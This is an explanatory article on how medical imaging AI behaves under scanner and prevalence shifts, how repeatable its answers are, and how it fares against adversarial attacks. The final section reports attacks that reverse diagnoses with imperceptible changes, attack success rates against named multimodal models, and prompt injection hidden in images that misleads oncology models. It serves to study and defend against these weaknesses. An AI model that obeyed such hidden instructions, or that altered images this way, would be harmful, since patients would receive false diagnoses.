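The first section's result for the breast lesion comes from this calculation. The lesion's two possible categories occurred in a ratio of 90 to 10 in training and 60 to 40 at the clinic. The figure for "probably benign" becomes 0.70 × 60/90 = 0.467, and the figure for the higher category becomes 0.30 × 40/10 = 1.2. Dividing each by their sum, 1.667, gives 0.28 and 0.72.

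The correction multiplies every lesion's odds of being in the higher category by the same number, here six, so the lesions stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. But decisions can change a great deal. In the winter outbreak, the odds of infection rise by a factor of 4.75, so a patient whose reported probability is 1% actually has a 4.6% chance of infection. The correction moves this patient from below the 1.3% test threshold to well above it.

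*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) uses the same weights and explains that they are valid only if images within each category look the same in both places. This would not hold if the outbreak brought in many patients at an early stage of infection, with only faint shadows on their X-rays. The classifier would then miss more of them, and multiplying the odds by a constant would not fix that. The original probabilities must also be well calibrated, and someone must know or estimate the new prevalence. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports, based on 30 medical classification tasks, that skipping the correction can severely affect calibration, the choice of threshold and estimates of performance.

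### When the images change

A new detector or new processing software can change the brightness, contrast and sharpness of an image while the patients stay the same. If an update adds 0.15 to every woman's mammography score, the women keep their places in the ranking, so the AUC does not change. But a threshold of 0.50 now selects every woman who would previously have scored above 0.35.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set a breast cancer classifier's threshold on images from a Hologic scanner and applied it to images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The classifier still ranked cancers above normal images about as well, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. The effect was largest on an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, where sensitivity plus specificity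 minus one was only 0.30. This measure is zero for a useless test and one for a perfect test. Realigning the scores without changing their order raised it to 0.65.

A 2023 Scottish evaluation showed how badly such changes can affect a commercial product. Researchers ran Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms from about 56,000 screening visits in the Grampian region between 2016 and 2019. Mia ranked the images very well, with an AUC of 0.95. Yet at the supplier's threshold it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test data, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader.

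The supplier then set new thresholds using local examinations that were not part of the test data, and the recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the human reader's. Sensitivity for cancers found at screening fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, or by 21 cancers out of 303. The original threshold would have recalled about 760 more women without such a cancer for each of those 21 extra cancers detected, which few screening programmes would accept.

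While choosing the thresholds, the researchers noticed that recalls jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines, matching the date of that machine's software upgrade. At a single fixed threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from between 8% and 13% with the old software to between 24% and 39% with the new. Mia had not changed, and the human reader's recall rate barely moved, so the radiologists' own work did not reveal the problem. Keeping recalls steady required a threshold of 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it.

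### Resetting thresholds in London and Switzerland

Google had to reset its thresholds when it ran its mammography program at 12 National Health Service sites in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the program on 115,973 stored examinations from five screening services, where it recalled 6.5% of women and the first human reader recalled 5.5%. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran it on 9,266 new examinations at the sites of two of those services, without affecting anyone's care.

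The recall rates after about two weeks were two to three times those of the human readers, so the researchers raised the thresholds.

| | Program, initial threshold | First reader, same weeks | Program, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, which service 1 met and service 2 missed. Poor ranking does not explain the miss, because the AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the stored and the new examinations.

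One likely cause was newer equipment. Among the stored examinations, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Kelly and colleagues also point to a different mix of women and to human readers who had become more reluctant to recall. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset, so the periods before and after it are not perfectly comparable. The sites found only 73 cancers in total, too few to show whether the higher thresholds caused the program to miss any.

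Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, explain that Google had initially chosen a separate threshold for each service. But those thresholds were based on data from around 2016, and seven or eight years later they were out of date.

A single screening programme may also need several thresholds at once. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 examinations from six sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. They compared one threshold for all machines with a separate threshold for each of the three mammography machine models in use.

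| Machine | Median score | Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged, shared → own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 67 → 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% | 19 → 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% | 23 → 27 of 35 |
| All | 7 | 18.6% | – | 12.7% | 109 → 111 of 130 |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of flagged examinations by almost a third and caught two more cancers. The true gain is probably smaller, because Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to test the thresholds on separate data. They chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With 130 cancers in 22,673 examinations, finding one cancer then counts as much as avoiding about 173 false alarms. A programme with other priorities would choose different thresholds.

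The software still missed 8 of 35 cancers on the Philips machine at the lower threshold. Its median score for cancers found at screening was 28 on that machine and 75 on the Siemens. According to an iCAD executive, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that this is why the software did poorly on the Philips, though image processing or positioning could also be responsible. They conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the software on such a machine.

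### When the ranking fails too

Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a classifier that no longer ranks patients correctly. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five networks on digitised film mammograms from the United States. They tested the four that had learned the task on images from China, India and the United Kingdom. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, fell by between 0.165 and 0.320 for all four networks on each foreign collection.

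The AUC of ResNet-50, the best network on the American images, fell from 0.867 to 0.568 in China, 0.547 in India and 0.630 in the United Kingdom. With the threshold set for 95% specificity, its sensitivity fell from 47% to between 11% and 14%; random scores would give 5%. Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM, two networks pretrained on large collections of mammograms, lost somewhat less performance in India, as did Mammo-CLIP in China, but their losses were still large.

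Temperature scaling improved calibration only slightly and recovered none of the lost AUC. Gabbualoy and colleagues fitted the temperature on the American images and applied it to the images from abroad, where it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.01 to 0.05. Mammo-CLIP's ECE on the Chinese images fell from 0.400 to 0.350, so its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 35 percentage points on average.

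The share of images with cancer ranged from 16% in the British collection to 70% in the Chinese one, which explains some of the poor calibration. But a change in prevalence alone would not lower the AUC, so the images, the types of cancer or the labelling must differ too. The benchmark can't separate these causes. The British mammograms were digitised film like the American ones, so a switch from film to digital images is not the whole explanation.

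Training on one old public collection makes this a harsh test. Commercial programs are usually trained on images from many kinds of scanner, but their results still vary widely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.890. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the AUC of a new study would fall, ran from 0.731 to 0.960. A screening programme therefore can't tell from the average alone whether its classifier will be excellent or mediocre.

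### Adjusting a threshold locally

The quickest way to adjust a classifier to a new scanner doesn't require knowing the patients' diagnoses. The hospital runs the classifier on recent images from the new scanner and compares the scores with those from the original scanner. The 2023 method by Roschewitz and colleagues replaces each new score with the score at the same percentile on the original scanner. The old threshold then selects about the same share of patients as before.

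In the study, 250 screening examinations from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and 500 gave nearly the best possible result. Many screening sites collect that many in days. The method reduced the ECE from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner. Each scanner needs its own adjustment, so that an upgrade to one machine doesn't affect the scores from another.

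Matching percentiles this way assumes that the disease is about as common as before and that the classifier still ranks patients as well as it did. If cancer were twice as common at the new site, the method would still flag the same share of women and miss some of the extra cases.

An analyst can also estimate prevalence from unlabelled images, but only under the opposite assumption, that the images within each category have not changed. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity normally flags 5.9% of a population in which 1% are ill, and a new scanner raises this to 14%. An analyst who attributed the rise to a change in prevalence $q$ would solve $0.90q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.14$ and conclude that 10.6% of patients are ill. The prevalence correction would then raise a reported risk of 1% to 10.6%, even though the new scanner had already made the scores too high.

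Before choosing a correction, a hospital therefore needs to know what has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares recent images with a reference sample, using both the classifier's scores and features from a second network trained on images without diagnoses. If the two sets differ, the method estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference cases to match it. If the image features then agree, a change in prevalence explains the difference. If they still disagree, the images have changed, and a second check of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed as well.

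Checking only a classifier's scores can miss a change of scanner. In tests with 250 mammography examinations, comparing scores detected 25% of the simulated scanner changes, while comparing features from any trained network detected at least 80%. Comparing scores was better at detecting changes in prevalence.

None of these checks shows how many cancers the classifier misses. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate to reset their thresholds because they did not yet know which women had cancer. A programme can estimate the recall rate quickly. With 1,000 examinations and a true rate of 10%, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points. But if the new images make tumours harder to detect, a threshold can produce the intended recall rate and still select the wrong women.

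Measuring sensitivity takes far more examinations than the 500 that suffice for matching percentiles. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. At the London sites, which found 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, 500 examinations would include about four cancers, and finding 150 to 200 would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

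A programme can save computing and storage by using all of its known cancers and only a sample of the healthy women, then giving the healthy women more weight to match the true prevalence. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) did this with Swedish data in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. A sample of 5,201 examinations gave nearly the same results as the full set of about 40,900, although its confidence intervals could be somewhat wider. Both contained the same 867 cancers, so the method does not reduce the number of cancers needed.

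The sample used to set the threshold must also resemble the women and machines the threshold is for. Schurz and colleagues tested three commercial programs with deliberately unsuitable samples. When they set the threshold on GE images and used it on Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the program. Setting it on Philips images and using it on GE images lowered the cancer detection rate by 13% to 33%. Leaving women with the densest breasts out of the sample, only about 3% of the healthy group, had no significant effect on the AUC but raised false positives by 27% to 35%. Even matching the manufacturer may not be enough, because the programs performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines.

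Outcomes also take a long time to learn. A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks of a recall, but a cancer that both the radiologists and the program missed may be found only years later. In the Swedish data, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, and 54% when they counted those diagnosed within 36 months. A short follow-up therefore leaves out many of the cancers that radiologists miss, which makes a program look worse compared with the radiologists. The St. Gallen study has this weakness because it counted missed cancers for only one year.

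Because they had to wait for three years of follow-up, Schurz and colleagues left out their most recent data, from 2019 to 2022, although they stress that a threshold should be based on current images. In Scotland, so few known cancers came from the upgraded machines that the supplier needed 35 more to set the second threshold. A programme that upgraded its machines every two years would never have three years of follow-up for the software in use.

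## Whether the same patient would get the same answer twice

A patient's score can change even when the scanner, its software and the mix of patients stay the same. Two photographs of the same retina differ slightly, and training the same network design twice on the same images produces two different classifiers. With a multimodal model, two doctors who word the same question differently may get opposite answers about one X-ray. Each source of variation needs its own test, because a classifier can be stable against one and unstable against another.

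*Automated interstitial lung abnormalities detection at CT* reports that a program for detecting early lung scarring gave identical scores when rerun on the same scan. This is expected, because a fixed network does the same arithmetic on the same numbers. It doesn't show whether a second scan of the same patient would get the same score.

### How often two readings disagree

Suppose a patient's scores over many retaken images follow a normal distribution. Let $d$ be the distance from the patient's average score to the decision threshold, measured in standard deviations of that patient's scores. A single score lands on the far side of the threshold with probability $q = \Phi(-d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two readings disagree when one lands on each side:

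$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2q(1-q).$$

At one standard deviation, $q$ is 15.9%, so two readings disagree 27% of the time.

| Distance from threshold, in standard deviations | Two readings disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

Researchers estimate the standard deviation of a patient's scores by imaging each patient twice within a short time. *EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating quantitative imaging, gives the usual formulas. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences between first and second scores, the standard deviation of a single patient's scores is $s_d/\sqrt{2}$. About 95% of the differences should fall within 1.96 $s_d$ of the average difference, a range called the limits of agreement. Limits of ±0.14 correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.05 for a single patient's scores. With a threshold of 0.50, a patient who averages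 0.55 would then get conflicting results from 27% of image pairs, and a patient who averages 0.60 would get them from 4%.

An agreement rate averaged over all patients can hide how often borderline patients get conflicting results. If 950 of 1,000 patients have an average score of 0.10 and the other 50, whose referral is in doubt, have an average score of 0.55, about 13 patients get conflicting results, all of them among those 50. The hospital could still report 98.7% agreement.

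The average standard deviation is also misleading if scores vary more near the threshold than elsewhere. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 on average but 0.15 for patients close to the threshold. Two readings of the patient whose score averages 0.60 would then disagree 38% of the time instead of 4%.

### Retaking the image

In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) measured repeatability on four tasks. Repeatability is the agreement between scores for images taken under the same conditions. They also tested whether scores become more repeatable with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off. The table gives their results for networks that choose between two labels and give scores from 0 to 1.

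| Images | Label changed | Limits of agreement | Label changed, with dropout | Limits, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 5% | 0.27 | 2% | 0.11 |
| Photographs of the cervix | 23% | 0.68 | 13% | 0.33 |
| Mammograms, for breast density | 22% | 0.58 | 19% | 0.48 |
| Retinas of premature babies | 31% | 0.88 | 25% | 0.55 |

The knee figures look best partly because the dataset had only one X-ray per knee, so the researchers used a mirrored copy as the second image. The retina figures may look worse than they should because the test included views of the eye that were not in the networks' training data.

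One network gave two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken on the same day, scores of 0.01 and 0.98. Lemay and colleagues found that scores varied most near the boundaries between labels. They attribute this partly to training, which discourages scores around 0.5. A borderline cervix may therefore score close to 0 on one photograph and close to 1 on the next. Scores that vary this way don't follow a normal distribution, so the formula above is only a rough guide for such networks.

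Monte Carlo dropout helped most near the boundaries, and about 20 runs were enough, but it didn't help every network. For the babies' retinas, Lemay and colleagues also trained a network to place each eye on a continuous scale of severity, which they then divided into three classes. With dropout, the share of babies whose class changed rose from 16% to 47%, but the limits of agreement stayed at 0.33 and so didn't reflect the difference.

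Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023), in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, tested a classifier on smartphone photographs from a screening programme in Lusaka. It sorts each photograph of the cervix into normal, indeterminate or precancer (including cancer). The classifier's results did not affect the women's care. Of 920 women with two photographs from the same visit, 79% got the same class on both. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

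| | Normal on other photograph | Indeterminate | Precancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on one photograph | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The middle class, "indeterminate", was the least stable, as expected, because it has a boundary on each side. Only about two thirds of women with an indeterminate result got the same result again. Another 23 women, or 2.5%, got "normal" on one photograph and "precancer" on the other.

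If a clinic treated only women in the precancer class, the two photographs would lead to different decisions for 75 women, or 8% of the total. Those 75 make up 31% of the 245 women who had a precancer result on at least one photograph. The agreement figure for the whole programme looks better because most of the women had no precancer result on either photograph.

These two studies tested networks that are now several years old. *Machine learning quantitative OCT derived fibrosis indicators for corneal haze evaluation* reports a newer but very small test, which used five scans of each cornea, all taken on the same day by the same operator. The classifier correctly labelled every scan of 10 healthy corneas and 5 with Fuchs' dystrophy, a disease that clouds the cornea. The scores of the healthy corneas varied widely, but the labels stayed correct because the two groups were far apart. The test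 therefore provides little evidence about patients with early disease.

Taking more images can help if their errors are independent. Averaging the scores of two photographs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$. For a patient one standard deviation from the threshold, two such averages disagree 14% of the time, about half as often as two single scores.

### Retraining the model

Models that perform equally well can give the same patient different answers, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to measure it in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The datasets consisted of abdominal CT scans, retinal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and images of blood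 cells.

To measure agreement on one image, they calculate the probability that two randomly chosen networks give it the same label. If $n_c$ of $M$ networks choose label $c$, this is

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{M(M-1)}.$$

Even a maximally divided group agrees some of the time, so they rescale the result to run from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity:

$$\text{APPA} = \frac{\text{PPA} - \text{PPA}_{\min}}{1 - \text{PPA}_{\min}}.$$

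Suppose 40 of 50 networks label an ultrasound image "malignant" and 10 label it "benign". Two networks picked at random give the same label 67% of the time, compared with 49% for a 25–25 split. The adjusted agreement, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all the networks give the same label, is therefore 0.36. If only one network gives a different label from the rest, it is 0.92.

Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if its adjusted agreement is below 1, so a single network that disagrees with the rest makes an image unstable. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with the ConvNeXt design to 50% for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2, though the 50% comes from a test set of only 156 images. These shares overstate a patient's risk of getting a different answer from one retrained model. That risk is closer to the rate at which two randomly chosen networks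 of the same design disagreed, which was about 11% for the breast ultrasound images and 0.4% for the blood cells.

The claim that the models are equally good also depends on the statistical test. Lockfisch and colleagues mainly checked whether the confidence intervals for two models' error rates overlapped. Only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments were distinguishable from the best in their group. There were so few ultrasound images that even models whose accuracies differed by 16 percentage points counted as equally good.

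McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses only the images on which exactly one of two models is right. On the abdominal CT test images, it could distinguish all but 12% of the other ConvNeXt networks from the best one. Picking the best network after seeing the test results may exaggerate its lead, and every group still contained other networks that the test couldn't distinguish from the best. But some of the disagreement between "equally valid" models arises because some are better than others. Developers can't reliably avoid the worse ones by picking the network that does best on validation images, since networks that did well on those often did poorly on the test images.

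Some images were misclassified by all 50 networks. These images have an adjusted agreement of 1, the same as images that every network got right, so retraining with new starting weights would never reveal the errors. The problem was noticeable for chest X-rays, where ensembles gave more stable answers but kept the mistakes that all their members shared.

A larger network can also change which patients get unstable predictions. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small EfficientNet with a larger one, accuracy on breast ultrasound rose by 4.4 percentage points and the share of stable images by 12.8. On chest X-rays, both measures barely changed, but 5.2% of the images switched between stable and unstable.

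Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure how instability depends on a patient's risk, which labels alone don't show. They use the decision flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put a patient on opposite sides of a threshold. They simulated patients with known risks, used a threshold of about 53%, and retrained each model 100 times. In some experiments they drew a new sample of training patients for each retraining. In others they kept the same sample and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The table shows the flip rates for their larger neural network.

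| True risk | New sample of 500 | New sample of 5,000 | New seed, same 500 | New seed, same 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 30–40% | 12.7% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 40–50% | 39.8% | 15.5% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| 50–60% | 40.4% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| 70–80% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Training on ten times as much data cut the flip rate near the threshold by more than half when the sample changed, but did not reduce the flips caused by the seed. Miller and Blume conclude that the seed can cause as much variation as a new sample. Their flip rates support this only loosely for the larger training set and not at all for the smaller one, where a new sample caused about five times as many flips as a new seed. An experiment that changes only some starting weights, like the one by Lockfisch and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how often answers flip when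 a developer retrains a product on new data.

Miller and Blume also trained models on records of heart attack patients, with a threshold of a 7% risk of dying within 30 days. The neural networks' predictions varied a great deal for high-risk patients, but this variation moved few of them across the threshold. A doctor could ignore it when deciding whether to treat, but not when telling a patient the odds of survival.

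A patient's result can change when a manufacturer updates its product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara, the program that decided which mammograms a second radiologist would read in the MASAI trial. Of 737 cancers found at screening, the newer version moved 58 up to the top score of 10 and moved 11 down from it. Under MASAI's rule, the update would give 58 more women with cancer a second reader and take one away from 11, a net gain of 47. Both radiologists had rated 3 of those 11 mammograms as clearly suspicious. These figures leave out women without cancer, so they can't show whether the newer version is better at picking out cancers or simply gives more women a 10.

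### Rewording the question

Multimodal models add a source of variation that ordinary classifiers don't have. A chest X-ray leaderboard from saillab, a group at the University of New Haven, tracks how often a model changes its yes-or-no answer when someone rewords a question about the same X-ray. In August 2026, the answer flipped in 8.4% of 24,336 pairs of questions.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used GPT-4 to write several rewordings of each question, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax". A second model, GPT-5-mini, kept a rewording only if it judged that the answer would be the same as the original's for every possible chest X-ray. A third model agreed with these judgements in 91.6% of a sample of 500 question pairs, so some rewordings may have changed the meaning, in which case a different answer could be right.

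The 8.4% covers the 500 hardest questions from each of three X-ray collections, according to the results file from saillab (2026), so it is not a typical rate for these models. The hardest questions were those on which models had flipped most often in the original study. The figure pools results from Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and counts Claude Opus 5 twice because it ran with two settings. The rates ranged from 5.7% for Kimi K3 to 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

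The wording may not account for all of the 8.4%, because multimodal models can give different answers to exactly the same question. The lab checked this for one model, GPT-5-mini, which is not part of the pooled figure.

| Source of X-rays | Answer changed, same question | Answer changed, reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| Spain | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Vietnam | 3.0% | 5.1% |

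For this model, repeating the same question accounts for more than half of the flips in every collection. The comparison is rough because the first column counts questions and the second counts pairs. The other three models did not get this check, so it is unclear how much of their 8.4% comes from rewording.

Wording alone can change the answers of some models. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran nine models at settings meant to remove random variation and found flip rates from 3% to 37%. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while changes of framing, such as asking whether there is "any sign of" a finding, changed 25% to 35%. In Google's MedGemma 4B, they traced part of the effect to an internal signal that was strong for formal questions and weak for casual ones. Formal questions made the model more likely to answer "no". Switching the signal off reduced flips from 15.6%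 to 10.8% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Putting every question into one fixed form reduced flips to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and a hospital could do this without access to the model's internals.

A low flip rate can also mean that a model ignores the image. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports that one version of LLaVA-Rad changed only 1.5% of its answers on the Spanish X-rays when the question was reworded. But 98.5% of its answers were both consistent across rewordings and unchanged when the image was removed. A model can also be stable and mostly wrong. The correct answer to all 500 questions about the Vietnamese X-rays was "yes", but GPT-5-mini answered "yes" to only 4.2% of them, and its flip rate was among the lowest on the leaderboard for that collection.

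Keeping a prompt's wording the same doesn't guarantee repeatable answers either. *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation* ran each of three prompts twice on the same images. The two runs agreed on how a tooth lay relative to nearby anatomy in 92.5% of images with one prompt and 52.5% with another.

### Is an unstable answer unfair to the patient?

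Lockfisch and colleagues argue that a patient whose diagnosis depends on a random seed gets an arbitrary answer, because nothing about the patient explains it. They accept Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. But patients arguably have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment, and they can't meaningfully consent to a decision that another equally good model would have reversed. They say that how far such a right extends is a question for ethicists and lawyers.

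Human readers disagree too. According to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, two radiologists can differ on breast density in up to 32.4% of examinations, even with a weighted kappa of 0.80 or more. Density can decide who is offered an MRI scan, as it did in the DENSE trial, so a patient's care can already depend on which radiologist reads the examination.

Software may even reduce this variation. *Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care* followed 61,177 American women who each had at least three mammograms. The breast density category stayed the same throughout for 81.0% of women when a program assigned it and for 56.8% when radiologists did. Density can change over the years, but it is less likely to rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The categories reversed direction in this way for 4.9% of women when the program assigned them and for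 15.3% when radiologists did. The study measured consistency, so it doesn't show whose categories were correct.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject a classifier merely because its answers can vary, but developers should still measure the variation. Two radiologists who disagree about a mammogram can discuss it, whereas a hospital that buys one trained network never sees the answers that the other 49 would have given. Radiologists also differ in what they miss, so a second one may catch what the first overlooked. If every hospital in a country uses the same network, a patient whom it misclassifies may get the same wrong answer at all of them.

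How much the patient loses depends on the kind of instability. If the scores are well calibrated and vary slightly around the threshold, the two actions are about equally good, so it matters little which one the patient gets. A woman with a precancerous cervix that scores 0.01 on one photograph and 0.98 on the next could lose a great deal. So could a patient whose image splits retrained networks evenly between two labels, since half of the networks must be wrong. In these cases the patient can object to the inaccuracy as much as to the arbitrariness.

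Consistency alone would not make diagnosis fair, because patients whose disease all 50 networks miss get the same wrong answer every time and are worse off than patients who have some chance of a correct one. Human raters can also agree on wrong answers. On the dental question about nearby anatomy, two raters agreed with each other on 85.0% of images, but each matched the reference answer on only 37.5%.

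Checking whether an answer is stable is easiest to justify when the check is quick and safe. A second smartphone photograph takes seconds, and a developer who has trained several networks can average their scores or send the cases on which they disagree to a clinician. Repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, so a hospital would need a better reason to do it.

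## What can be guaranteed about small changes to an image

The repeat photographs in the previous section differed by chance. Someone who wants a particular diagnosis can search for the small change that most affects the classifier's output. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example. It may look identical to the original, but the classifier gives it a different label, often with very high confidence. Retaking the image many times would probably not reveal this weakness, because chance rarely produces such a change. Ruling out such changes requires a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the output stays the same for every change up to a stated size.

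### How a tiny change can reverse a diagnosis

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 255 grey levels. Suppose that raising any one value by one grey level moves the logit for "cancer" up or down by 0.0001. If random noise changes every value by one level, most of the effects cancel out and the logit typically moves by about 0.04. If every change pushes the logit in the same direction, the logit moves by 15, which is enough to turn a 99.9% probability of cancer into 0.1%. Real networks are more complicated, but small effects can add up in them too.

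In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial attacks on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. In one test, the attacker had access to the classifier itself. In another, the attacker had only a separately trained network of the same design and altered images to fool that network, hoping they would also fool the real classifier.

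| Accuracy | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Altered, attacker has the classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered, attacker has a similar network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

When the attacker had access to the classifier, the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%, so trusting only confident answers would not have protected a doctor.

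Finlayson and colleagues also argued that medicine gives people reasons to attack classifiers, and an article in *Science* brought the argument to a wider audience in 2019. Their examples were hypothetical. Many American dermatologists earn more when they operate more, so if an insurer paid for surgery only after a classifier had confirmed the diagnosis, a dishonest dermatologist could alter photographs of borderline moles, where even an expert reviewer could not be sure the label was wrong. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal photographs to avoid paying for treatment, and a drug company could alter the scans used to measure tumours in a trial.

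*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which changes of about one grey level cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

### Attacks on newer medical models

Many newer systems build on foundation models, which are large networks that are trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single noise pattern that can mislead such a model on almost any tissue image. Adding it to small image patches cut the accuracy of a classifier built on one foundation model from 97.4% to 12.3%. It also cut accuracy for models not used to design it, from 97.2% to 25.5% for one and from 96.4% to 48.7% for another. The pattern was nearly invisible on the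 original images but noticeable on some from another collection.

The effect on whole slides was much smaller. When a language model combined information from many patches to answer diagnostic questions, its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining patches does not remove the damage, and this is true of some questions. For example, accuracy on whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. But the overall loss was small, so results on patches are a poor guide to how much patients would be harmed. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models.

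Multimodal models are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) altered images of 18 confirmed cancers. When they had full access to Google's MedGemma, more than 80% of their attacks succeeded. Attacks prepared on other models succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5, 37% against MedGemma and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The sample is too small for a firm ranking, and newer models have since replaced the commercial ones. Attackers can also hide written instructions in an image, and *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* found that this could mislead all four multimodal models tested.

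Adapting a model to medical images can make it more fragile. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL, on questions about medical images. Before medical training, the model answered 78% of them correctly on clean images and 60% under attack. Ordinary medical training raised its accuracy on clean images to 95% but lowered its accuracy under attack to 26%. A hospital that compared only accuracy on clean images would choose the more fragile version.

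### Whether anyone would attack a hospital's classifier

All of these attacks were experiments. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) treats an attacker without full access to the classifier as the most realistic threat. In its experiments, attacks were considerably weaker when the attacker's substitute network and the hospital's classifier had been trained on different images. Earlier medical studies had trained both networks on the same data, so their results probably overstate what an outsider could do to a product trained on private images. Attacks carried over much better when both networks had started from the same public pretraining, which is common in medical imaging.

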